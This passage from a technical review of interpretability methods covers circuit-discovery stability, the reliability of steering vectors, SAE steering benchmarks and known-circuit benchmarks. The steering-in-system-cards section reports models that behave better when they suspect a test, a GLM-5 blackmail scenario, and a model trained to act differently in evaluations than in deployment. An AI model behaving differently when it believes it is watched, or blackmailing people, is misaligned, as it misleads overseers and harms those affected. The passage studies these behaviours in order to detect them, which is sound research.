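| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

Two random specifications disagree roughly 73.2% of the time, since their chance of agreeing is approximately the sum of the squared shares of the nine statements, or 0.268. If all nine statements were equally common, they would disagree 88.9% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one credits early layers and the other credits late layers, and Mahale considers them contradictory.

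Agreeing on one choice in advance would not have eliminated the disagreement. With the metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed, and with any other single choice fixed, at least 70% did. The seed made almost no difference, although Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts can change a circuit's edges considerably. Most such changes would not affect a statement as coarse as "early layers, distributed".

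The edges themselves also differed. At the median Jaccard index of 0.04, two circuits of 200 edges share about 15. Two random circuits of that size would share only one or two, so the overlap is above chance, but most of the edges in each circuit are still absent from the other.

### The effect of circuit size

The specifications produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Mahale reports how often the statements differ when both circuits have the same number of edges, and gives the same figure for random sets of edges.

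| Edges | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

With size held fixed, overall disagreement falls from 73.2% to 27.5% for the discovered circuits, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without this control, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, which had 67.7% disagreement. Mahale planned that comparison in advance but does not treat its direction as a finding.

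The contradiction between early and late layers is also weaker than it looks. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges received the same statement, and the totals imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for about 87% of the specifications that gave this statement. The "late layers, sparse" statements come from small circuits, mostly those with 10 edges. Both statements could be true of the same mechanism if its few strongest connections are in late layers and its many weaker ones are mostly in early layers.

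Circuit size also affects the Jaccard index. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of only 0.001 with it. Pairs of these two sizes make up about 18% of all pairs, so the median of 0.04 partly reflects the range of sizes.

However, 27.5% probably understates the remaining disagreement. It averages over all pairs of equal size, and more than a third of these are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. At every size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagree. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits disagree less than discovered ones. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 heads and MLPs, so they all produce the same statement. The perfect agreement among very large circuits may also come from how the program writes its statements.

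A more basic problem is that many of the small circuits perform the task poorly. The accuracy of Mahale's circuits rises with size from 51% to 95%. If a circuit counts as correct when it prefers the right name to the repeated one, as is common for this task, 51% is about chance. In that case, the smallest circuits don't identify indirect objects, so disagreement among them is little evidence of how GPT-2 does.

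Multiverse analysis in general has this difficulty, because it normally gives every specification the same weight. *Agentic Path Maps* warns that poorly justified alternatives can hide meaningful effects and that there is no single correct multiverse. Each of Mahale's options has a published precedent, but some combinations of them may not be sensible. For example, a researcher who got a 10-edge circuit with 51% accuracy would presumably try another setting before publishing it.

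### Limits of the study

The study is a single-author preprint covering one model, one task and one software library, which Miller and colleagues released with their work on faithfulness. The library does not include optimal ablation. Mahale infers that 73.2% is a lower bound for the full set of defensible methods, but this doesn't follow, because additional methods could agree with the most common statement.

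The threshold rule discarded 52% of the specifications. It removed 78% of those that used sufficiency as the metric but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much damage removing the circuit does. Comprehensiveness's share of the specifications rose from a planned quarter to 52%. A different rule might have changed the disagreement rate substantially. The confidence interval of 72.5% to 73.8% doesn't include this uncertainty because it covers only variation within the remaining specifications.

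Mahale has pre-registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, with criteria for success. Mahale had not run it when the preprint appeared on 12 August 2026, and no results seem to have been published by early October.

### Different edges, same accuracy

Mahale varied the method, whereas Makou and colleagues kept it fixed and varied how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the model has to copy the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so it isn't obvious why a model would need a different mechanism for each.

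The experimenters sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set mixed words from all four bands. For each set, they drew three samples of prompts and ran ACDC on each, an automated search that removes edges one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They repeated this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

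In the largest model, word frequency explained little of the difference between circuits. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, while circuits from two samples of the same band scored only 0.39.

The circuits were much more alike in performance than in their edges. In the four larger models, circuits had an average accuracy of 88–96% on the band they came from and 86–95% on the others. Keeping only the edges found in all five circuits from one sample lowered accuracy, but keeping those found in at least three recovered at least 99% of the loss. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch, in which the edges suggest that the model treats rare and common words differently but the circuits' performance doesn't reliably support that.

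They also tested the edges that seemed to belong to only one band. Adding these to the strict core helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. This figure may not isolate the effect of those edges, because in all five models the reported gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. That would be expected if the experimenters had added all of a circuit's remaining edges instead of only those unique to one band. Even then, the result would show that whole circuits transfer well between bands.

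Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the bands of more common words scored 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Circuits also transferred well on a second task, subject-verb agreement, but there the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

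To check that the method could find specialised circuits, the experimenters built a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. Under one rule the model copied from the prompt, and under the other it ignored the prompt and used a memorised table. In six models, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. The same search then found circuits with an index of 0.21 across the two rules and 0.79 within a rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect a clean separation, although separate mechanisms in a large language model might overlap much more.

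Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. They patched the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patch at least 94% of the time. But they report results from the layer where patching worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in one model and 23 of 24 in another. By then the stream probably already contains the answer, so the patch could succeed even if the model had computed the two prompts' answers in different ways.

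Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why the circuits differ: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally valid, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They consider the first two directly supported and the third possible but unproven.

A search can also return one circuit for two mechanisms, so the number of circuits found does not prove the number of mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing searches to datasets that mixed two tasks with distinct mechanisms, and found that the searches could merge both mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes grouping the prompts by their edge scores before averaging.

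### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

To address the objection that the circuits from the 7,561 specifications were merely different versions of the same mechanism, Mahale recorded whether each circuit answered each prompt correctly. Versions of the same mechanism should behave alike on individual prompts, but pairs of circuits had the same result 60.3% of the time.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If two circuits each answer 60 of 100 prompts correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 36 and both wrong on about 16, so they agree on 52. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

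κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is 0 if the circuits agree on 52 prompts, 0.5 if they agree on 76 and 1 if they agree on all 100. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed almost exactly as often as would be expected from their accuracies alone. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable.

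Makou and colleagues also measured kappa, and their values were hardly higher. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits had the same result on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. They interpret the low kappa as a sign that errors vary from one run of the search to the next. Mahale took the measure from their work but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar values.

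Kappa can't distinguish between them because it depends only on which prompts the circuits get wrong. Suppose two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly and fail on different ones. They agree on 90 prompts, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05. Yet for most purposes these circuits are interchangeable. They could share nearly all of their mechanism and differ only in a few weak edges that matter on difficult prompts. A low kappa is much more informative when circuits make many errors, but Mahale's least accurate circuits may be close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated whatever the mechanism.

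High agreement between two circuits wouldn't show that they work in the same way either. In the invented network, units 1 and 2 always give the same answer as units 3 and 4, but the two pairs use different algorithms. (Kappa is undefined for them because neither pair makes any errors.) Accuracy on other bands, which Makou and colleagues rely on most, also doesn't show that two circuits work in the same way, only that a circuit still works on new words.

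Kappa also requires both circuits to be tested on the same prompts. In the study by Makou and colleagues, each of the three samples had its own test prompts. Circuits from the same band always came from different samples, which may explain why their kappa was lower. In Mahale's study, the seed selects the prompts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the final scoring used the same prompts for every circuit. If it didn't, a kappa near zero would be expected even for identical circuits.

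The two sets of circuits also differ in quality. In the four larger models, every circuit that Makou and colleagues found kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When they ranked edges by EAP-IG score and kept as many as ACDC had, the circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's searches all used methods from the same faster, gradient-based family as EAP-IG. The two studies' conclusions are therefore compatible. Defensible settings often produce circuits that disagree, and different edges in circuits that perform a task well do not necessarily show that the model uses different mechanisms. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would compare the two studies more directly.

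### Using the disagreement to sort edges

Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge enters the circuit across different analytic settings, then sorts the edges into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. It has tested this only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

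The frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes, as *CIRCUS* acknowledges. Voting can also discard a real mechanism if the model has two ways of doing the same thing. If half the searches on the invented network returned units 1 and 2 and the other half returned units 3 and 4, no unit would appear in a majority of the circuits, so the core would be empty.

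## Steering vectors on new prompts and new models

Researchers who use steering vectors usually make a simpler claim than those who search for circuits. They claim that a single direction in a model's activations represents a concept, such as honesty or a wish to avoid being shut down. Their main evidence is that adding a vector in that direction makes the model express the concept more strongly. But when other researchers tested such vectors on more prompts and models, the effect was often weak and sometimes reversed.

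### Building and applying a steering vector

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method. In one prompt, they asked a chat model whether it would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and offered the answers "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The target concept is the belief that no human is watching, so B is the positive answer.

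1. The experimenter runs the prompt once with each answer and records the residual stream at the answer letter, in one chosen layer.
2. They subtract the activation for the negative answer from the activation for the positive one, and average this difference over all the training prompts. The result is the steering vector, v.
3. On a new prompt, they add λv to the activation at the last token in the same layer, where λ sets the strength.

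Averaging should cancel out features specific to any one question. Tan and colleagues also randomised which letter marked the positive answer, so that v would not just represent the difference between "A" and "B". They tried every layer on a separate set of prompts and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

They scored each vector by measuring the logit difference between the positive and negative answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitting a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the concept.

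### What a change in output can show

The step from steering to representation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each basic concept has one direction that works throughout activation space. If this is true and v is the right direction, adding v should strengthen the concept on any prompt. But a vector that represents nothing in particular can also change the output. For a small push, any smooth measure m of the output changes by approximately

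m(h + λv) − m(h) ≈ λ(v · ∇m(h))

where h is the activation before steering and ∇m(h) is the gradient of m at that point. The right-hand side is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to the gradient, so almost any vector has some effect, and the effect grows in proportion to λ. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about earlier evidence for the hypothesis. Success on the kind of prompts that supplied the vector shows only that the model is roughly linear nearby.

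To argue that a steering vector represents a concept, a researcher should show that it changes the model's output, that it also works on prompts unlike the ones it came from, and that unrelated vectors of similar size don't have the same effect. Even then, the model may not use that direction when it runs without steering.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as political views, short-sightedness and power-seeking. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect. The logit differences below are invented.

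| Prompt | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |

On prompt 3, the vector makes the positive answer less likely, even though the average slope is positive, at 1.0. Tan and colleagues found prompts like this in every dataset, and in several datasets they made up almost half of the total. This may happen because the gradient in the formula above varies from prompt to prompt while the vector stays the same, so their product can change sign.

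Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although the training data were balanced, many vectors worked better when the positive answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. A model's general preference for answer A can't explain this, because it would shift the logit difference by the same amount at every steering strength and leave the slope unchanged. These format effects explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but only a minority of it in others.

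A poor choice of layer doesn't seem to explain why some datasets steer badly. When the experimenters repeated the search over layers for the datasets that steered worst, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. The experimenters suggest that some behaviours may not have a linear representation, or that the model may represent what humans call one behaviour as several different things.

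Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding instructions such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the prompts, either in the system message or before the question. Vectors that had worked well without the instructions mostly still worked. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and new settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But rank correlation doesn't measure changes in effect size, and the effects were weaker on average in the new settings, particularly for Qwen.

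Steering vectors also tended to transfer better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlations between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but the pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

If steering worked well on a dataset in one model, it usually worked well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Both models are now old, and all the tests used multiple-choice questions, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still treats variation between individual prompts as a central issue and looks for geometric properties that predict where steering will be reliable.

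### Three methods on many more models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering results carry over to other models. They took three published methods whose inventors had tried them on only a few models, and ran one on 10 models and the other two on up to 36. The models came from 14 families and had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the word probabilities at the final layer with those the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. It doesn't change any activations. The original study used only the first generation of Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, only Pythia 6.9B improved on this measure.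 Five stayed the same and three got worse, with Qwen 2 72B falling from 44% to 39%.

Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had computed its scores from numbers wrongly treated as log-probabilities, which could favour longer or shorter answers. After they corrected this, DoLa's gain for Llama 7B on a second TruthfulQA measure fell from 23 points to 11. The original result therefore only partly reproduced and mostly failed to generalise.

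The other two methods do intervene on activations. They try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a single vector. For example, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, the model can usually name the capital of another country. The vector should let it do so without the list.

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of attention heads that the experimenter selects by activation patching. The experimenter then adds this vector to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation from one layer of a run with examples, and it replaces the activation in the run without them. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which each method recovered a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

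| Fraction of accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. With the default settings, the vectors failed to recover even half of the accuracy in 53% of cases. Tuning helped a great deal. The tuning search covered eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. The tuned figures will be somewhat too high by chance, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best of these scores on a test of 50 word pairs.

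These results also challenge the idea behind function vectors, that a handful of attention heads carry the task a model learns from examples. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. Other combinations of model and task worked with few heads, so the idea may be right for some of them. Da Silva and colleagues looked to architecture and training to explain the differences between models but found no clear pattern. Task vectors were more consistent in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

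### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A steering vector can also be a direction, or feature, from an SAE's dictionary. A language model usually writes each feature's label after reading texts on which the feature is active. If the label is right and the feature affects the output, strengthening the feature should make the steered model write about the concept in the label.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark to compare this approach with alternatives. (This is the Wu who defended DAS, and Geiger and Potts are again co-authors.) They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, using the labels in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Each method then had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed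 the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. Two later examples show how this works. Gemma, with an "alcohol" feature strengthened, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about drinking. It scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature strengthened, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama by recommending Beijing. That earned 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and therefore 0 overall.

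The table shows average steering scores for some of the methods. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
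| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained only to detect | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs were much worse at steering than prompting and fine-tuning, and somewhat worse than a simple difference of averages. They steered better than the linear probe, even though the probe was among the best detectors. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. A direction can therefore detect a concept reliably without being a good way to make the model express it.

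Wu and colleagues attribute the low SAE scores at least partly to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader themes. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) and reported that SAEs could perform almost as well as LoRA.

### What changed between the two studies

| | AxBench | The 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
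| Source of concepts | Neuronpedia's automatic labels | Tags that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums |
| Choice of features | A random sample of labelled features | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag in each forum |
| Intervention | Adds the feature's direction | Holds the feature at a fixed value |
| Strength | Chosen separately for each concept, from 14 options | Chosen separately for each feature, from 20 options |
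| Instructions per concept | 5 to choose the strength, 5 to score it | 20, used in rotation for both purposes |
| Score | Harmonic mean of three ratings | The same |

Jørgensen and Hansen matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and on few words elsewhere. They also discarded features with a low estimated effect on the output, but this made only a modest difference.

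They present the choice of strength as a further improvement because they understood AxBench to have used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength independently for each concept, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

As a control in their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen ran their own procedure on 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores largely agreed with AxBench. The improvement in SAE steering therefore evidently came from choosing different features and labels, not from changing the layers and the type of intervention. In another comparison, the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so better labelling can't account for all of the improvement.

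The AxBench result therefore reproduced. AxBench measured how well a typical catalogue feature steers towards its label, while Jørgensen and Hansen's reply measured how well the best features steer towards concepts that suit those features. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept might not find a suitable feature.

The claim that SAEs nearly match LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used the original concepts, and did not run LoRA on the new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA and the difference of averages might score higher too. Prompting still beat SAEs overall, although SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating alone.

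The judge may also have underrated some steering. It gave no credit for the concept when a feature labelled "training" made Gemma draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs, so their positive result has yet to generalise beyond Gemma.

### Steering as evidence in system cards

These disagreements matter in practice because developers now use steering in safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. Experimenters use steering, for example, to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They suppress the direction that seems to represent "this is a test" and look for worse behaviour.

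According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, subtracting such a vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, in a passage quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports modest increases overall from the same kind of experiment across a range of alignment tests. The natural interpretation is that the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test, but steering could also have disturbed its behaviour in some other way. The size of the change isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

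Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. These details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's own post. The team placed GLM-5 in a fictional scenario where it could use blackmail, and steered all its layers at once. They also tested its mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not simply broken the model.

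The control vectors came from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with testing or safety. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The vector from this pair changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting testing with deployment. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, whereas steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and often to statements by GLM-5 that it was in an evaluation.

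A large change in behaviour is not enough to show that a vector worked by suppressing the model's awareness of a test. Awareness may still matter, because the shelf vector changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being tested and so may have altered the same awareness by accident. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing, but recommends caution about safety claims that rely on steering.

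The result also affects the choice of control. A vector of random numbers probably has little to do with how the model's activations normally vary, so it may have a weak effect even at full size. A contrast between two real sentences is a stricter control. One such control is not enough, because its effect may be unusual. If the experimenter compares the vector of interest with 19 unrelated vectors of the same size, and all 20 are equally likely to have the largest effect, the vector of interest will rank first only 5% of the time.

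Researchers can also test the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. This is better evidence that steering can reveal hidden behaviour than a rise in misalignment alone, because the researchers knew what the model should do when it thought nobody was testing it. But they had trained that behaviour into the model, and evaluation awareness that develops during ordinary training may not respond to steering in the same way.

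## Testing methods on known circuits and untrained networks

Nobody knows the true mechanisms inside GPT-2 or Llama, so when two methods disagree about them, researchers can't check whether either is right. Two controls partly address this problem. Researchers can build a known mechanism into a network and test whether a method finds it, or they can run the method on a network with random weights and test whether it still reports a mechanism.

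### Building a model around a known circuit

The most direct way to get a known circuit is to write one. Tracr, a software tool, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every component does. But compiled models look very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they use only a small part of the network. A search method that does well on them could still fail on a trained model.

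Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones. They adapted interchange intervention training, which fixes where a variable should be and changes the weights until it is there, whereas DAS searches for the variable in a fixed network. The experimenter assigns each part of the program to a component of the new transformer, patches the program and the transformer in the same way, and trains the transformer to give the patched program's output.

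The original technique never patches the components that have no assigned part, so it doesn't stop them from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the transformer adds the outputs of three components. The assigned one outputs 3x + 2, and the other two output x and −x. The transformer always gives the right answer, and patching the assigned component always has the right effect. But when x is 1, patching the component that outputs x with its value for x = 5 changes the transformer's output from 5 to 9, even though that component is outside the official circuit.

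Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also patching the unassigned components during training and penalising any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of patch gave the right result on every validation example. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. In the example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.

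The extra penalty stops unassigned components from passing on information about the input, but they can still output a constant that later layers need. Mean-ablating a component had an effect only if it was in the circuit, but zero-ablating some components outside the circuit also had an effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues had found the same dependence on the type of ablation in their tiny compiled transformer.

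### What search methods recover

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on their 16 main models. They measured how often each method ranked a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC would score higher in about 74% of random pairs of results, one from each method. An earlier comparison did not show which of these two methods was better. It relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in trained models, where nobody can be sure of the true circuit. The new result is therefore a good argument for testing methods on models whose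 circuits are known.

Plain EAP's failure may be due more to the test models than to EAP itself. EAP relies on a single gradient, and Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. That doesn't follow if the failure comes from how they trained the small models. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models, since each test model has one simple circuit, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

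### A benchmark with two tracks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to rank methods. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding variables. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks cover indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions, and the second track adds a task about cities. The benchmark tests every method on the same altered version of each prompt and keeps some test prompts private.

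In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

circuit–model distance (CMD) = area between f(k) and 1, over the same range

A method whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 1 gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If leaving out harmful heads raises the faithfulness to 1.5 at every circuit size, the CPR improves to 1.5 and the CMD worsens to 0.5. Mueller and colleagues report the two scores separately because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" to mean both performing the task well and matching the model.

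Both scores give most of their weight to very large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the range, and those with up to 1% make up only a hundredth. If one method's circuits become perfectly faithful at 1% of the edges and another's at 5%, and smaller circuits have zero faithfulness, their CMDs are 0.01 and 0.05. The difference can therefore look trivial on the leaderboard even though it matters a great deal to someone who wants a small circuit.

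EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures, and several other methods came close. But for the four language models, a good score shows only that the circuits reproduce the model's output. The correct circuit is known for only one model in the circuit track, a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained, following InterpBench, to solve the indirect object task with a chosen circuit. The table compares results on that model with CMD on the same task in two language models.

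| Method | Ranking of true edges in the built model (1 is best) | CMD, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
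| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 but ranks the true edges of the model built with a known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss their joint effects. Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without intervening, recovers the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG, but the circuits it finds in the language models are much less faithful.

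The ranking of the two versions of EAP also reverses between GPT-2 and the known circuit. On GPT-2, the version that uses values from another prompt had a far better CMD, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the benchmark ablates with the same kind of value. On the known circuit, the version that uses mean values did slightly better. A good CMD may partly reflect the use of the same kind of value in both the search and the test.

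Results from one small model are not enough to conclude that faithfulness is a poor guide to the true circuit. Random edges scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths in that column may well be noise. The built model may also be unusual. It would help to report CMD for the built model too, so that both scores describe the same network.

### Searching for variables

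The second track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model doing addition stores whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base carries, so patching just that variable from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32.

DAS did best overall. In isolating a city's continent from its country and language in Gemma, for instance, it reached an average accuracy of 75% across layers, compared with 66% for choosing individual neurons, 64% for choosing SAE features, and 48% for patching the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. They are not surprised that DAS did best, since it was the only method that learned its features from the hypothesis under test.

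No method did well on the carried 1. DAS averaged 31% in Gemma, which is about chance, and 54% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a linear direction can't capture. The variable track has no model with a known answer, so a low score can mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis is false.

### Later results on the leaderboard

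By November 2025, three teams had entered eight more circuit methods in the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team averaged the edge scores of several methods, which raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A second team resampled the training prompts, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and made two other changes to how it selected edges. It generally matched or slightly improved on the best CMD, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

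Arad and colleagues see no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric. They don't report a score on the built model for any of the new entries. The gains therefore show that the circuits match the model's performance more closely or, for CPR, exceed it, but they don't show that the new methods are better at finding the right edges.

In the variable track, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. Average accuracy in Llama rose from 75% to 83–84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Versions with and without a small extra network did about equally well. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. One such control is to run the method on an untrained model.

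### The dead salmon

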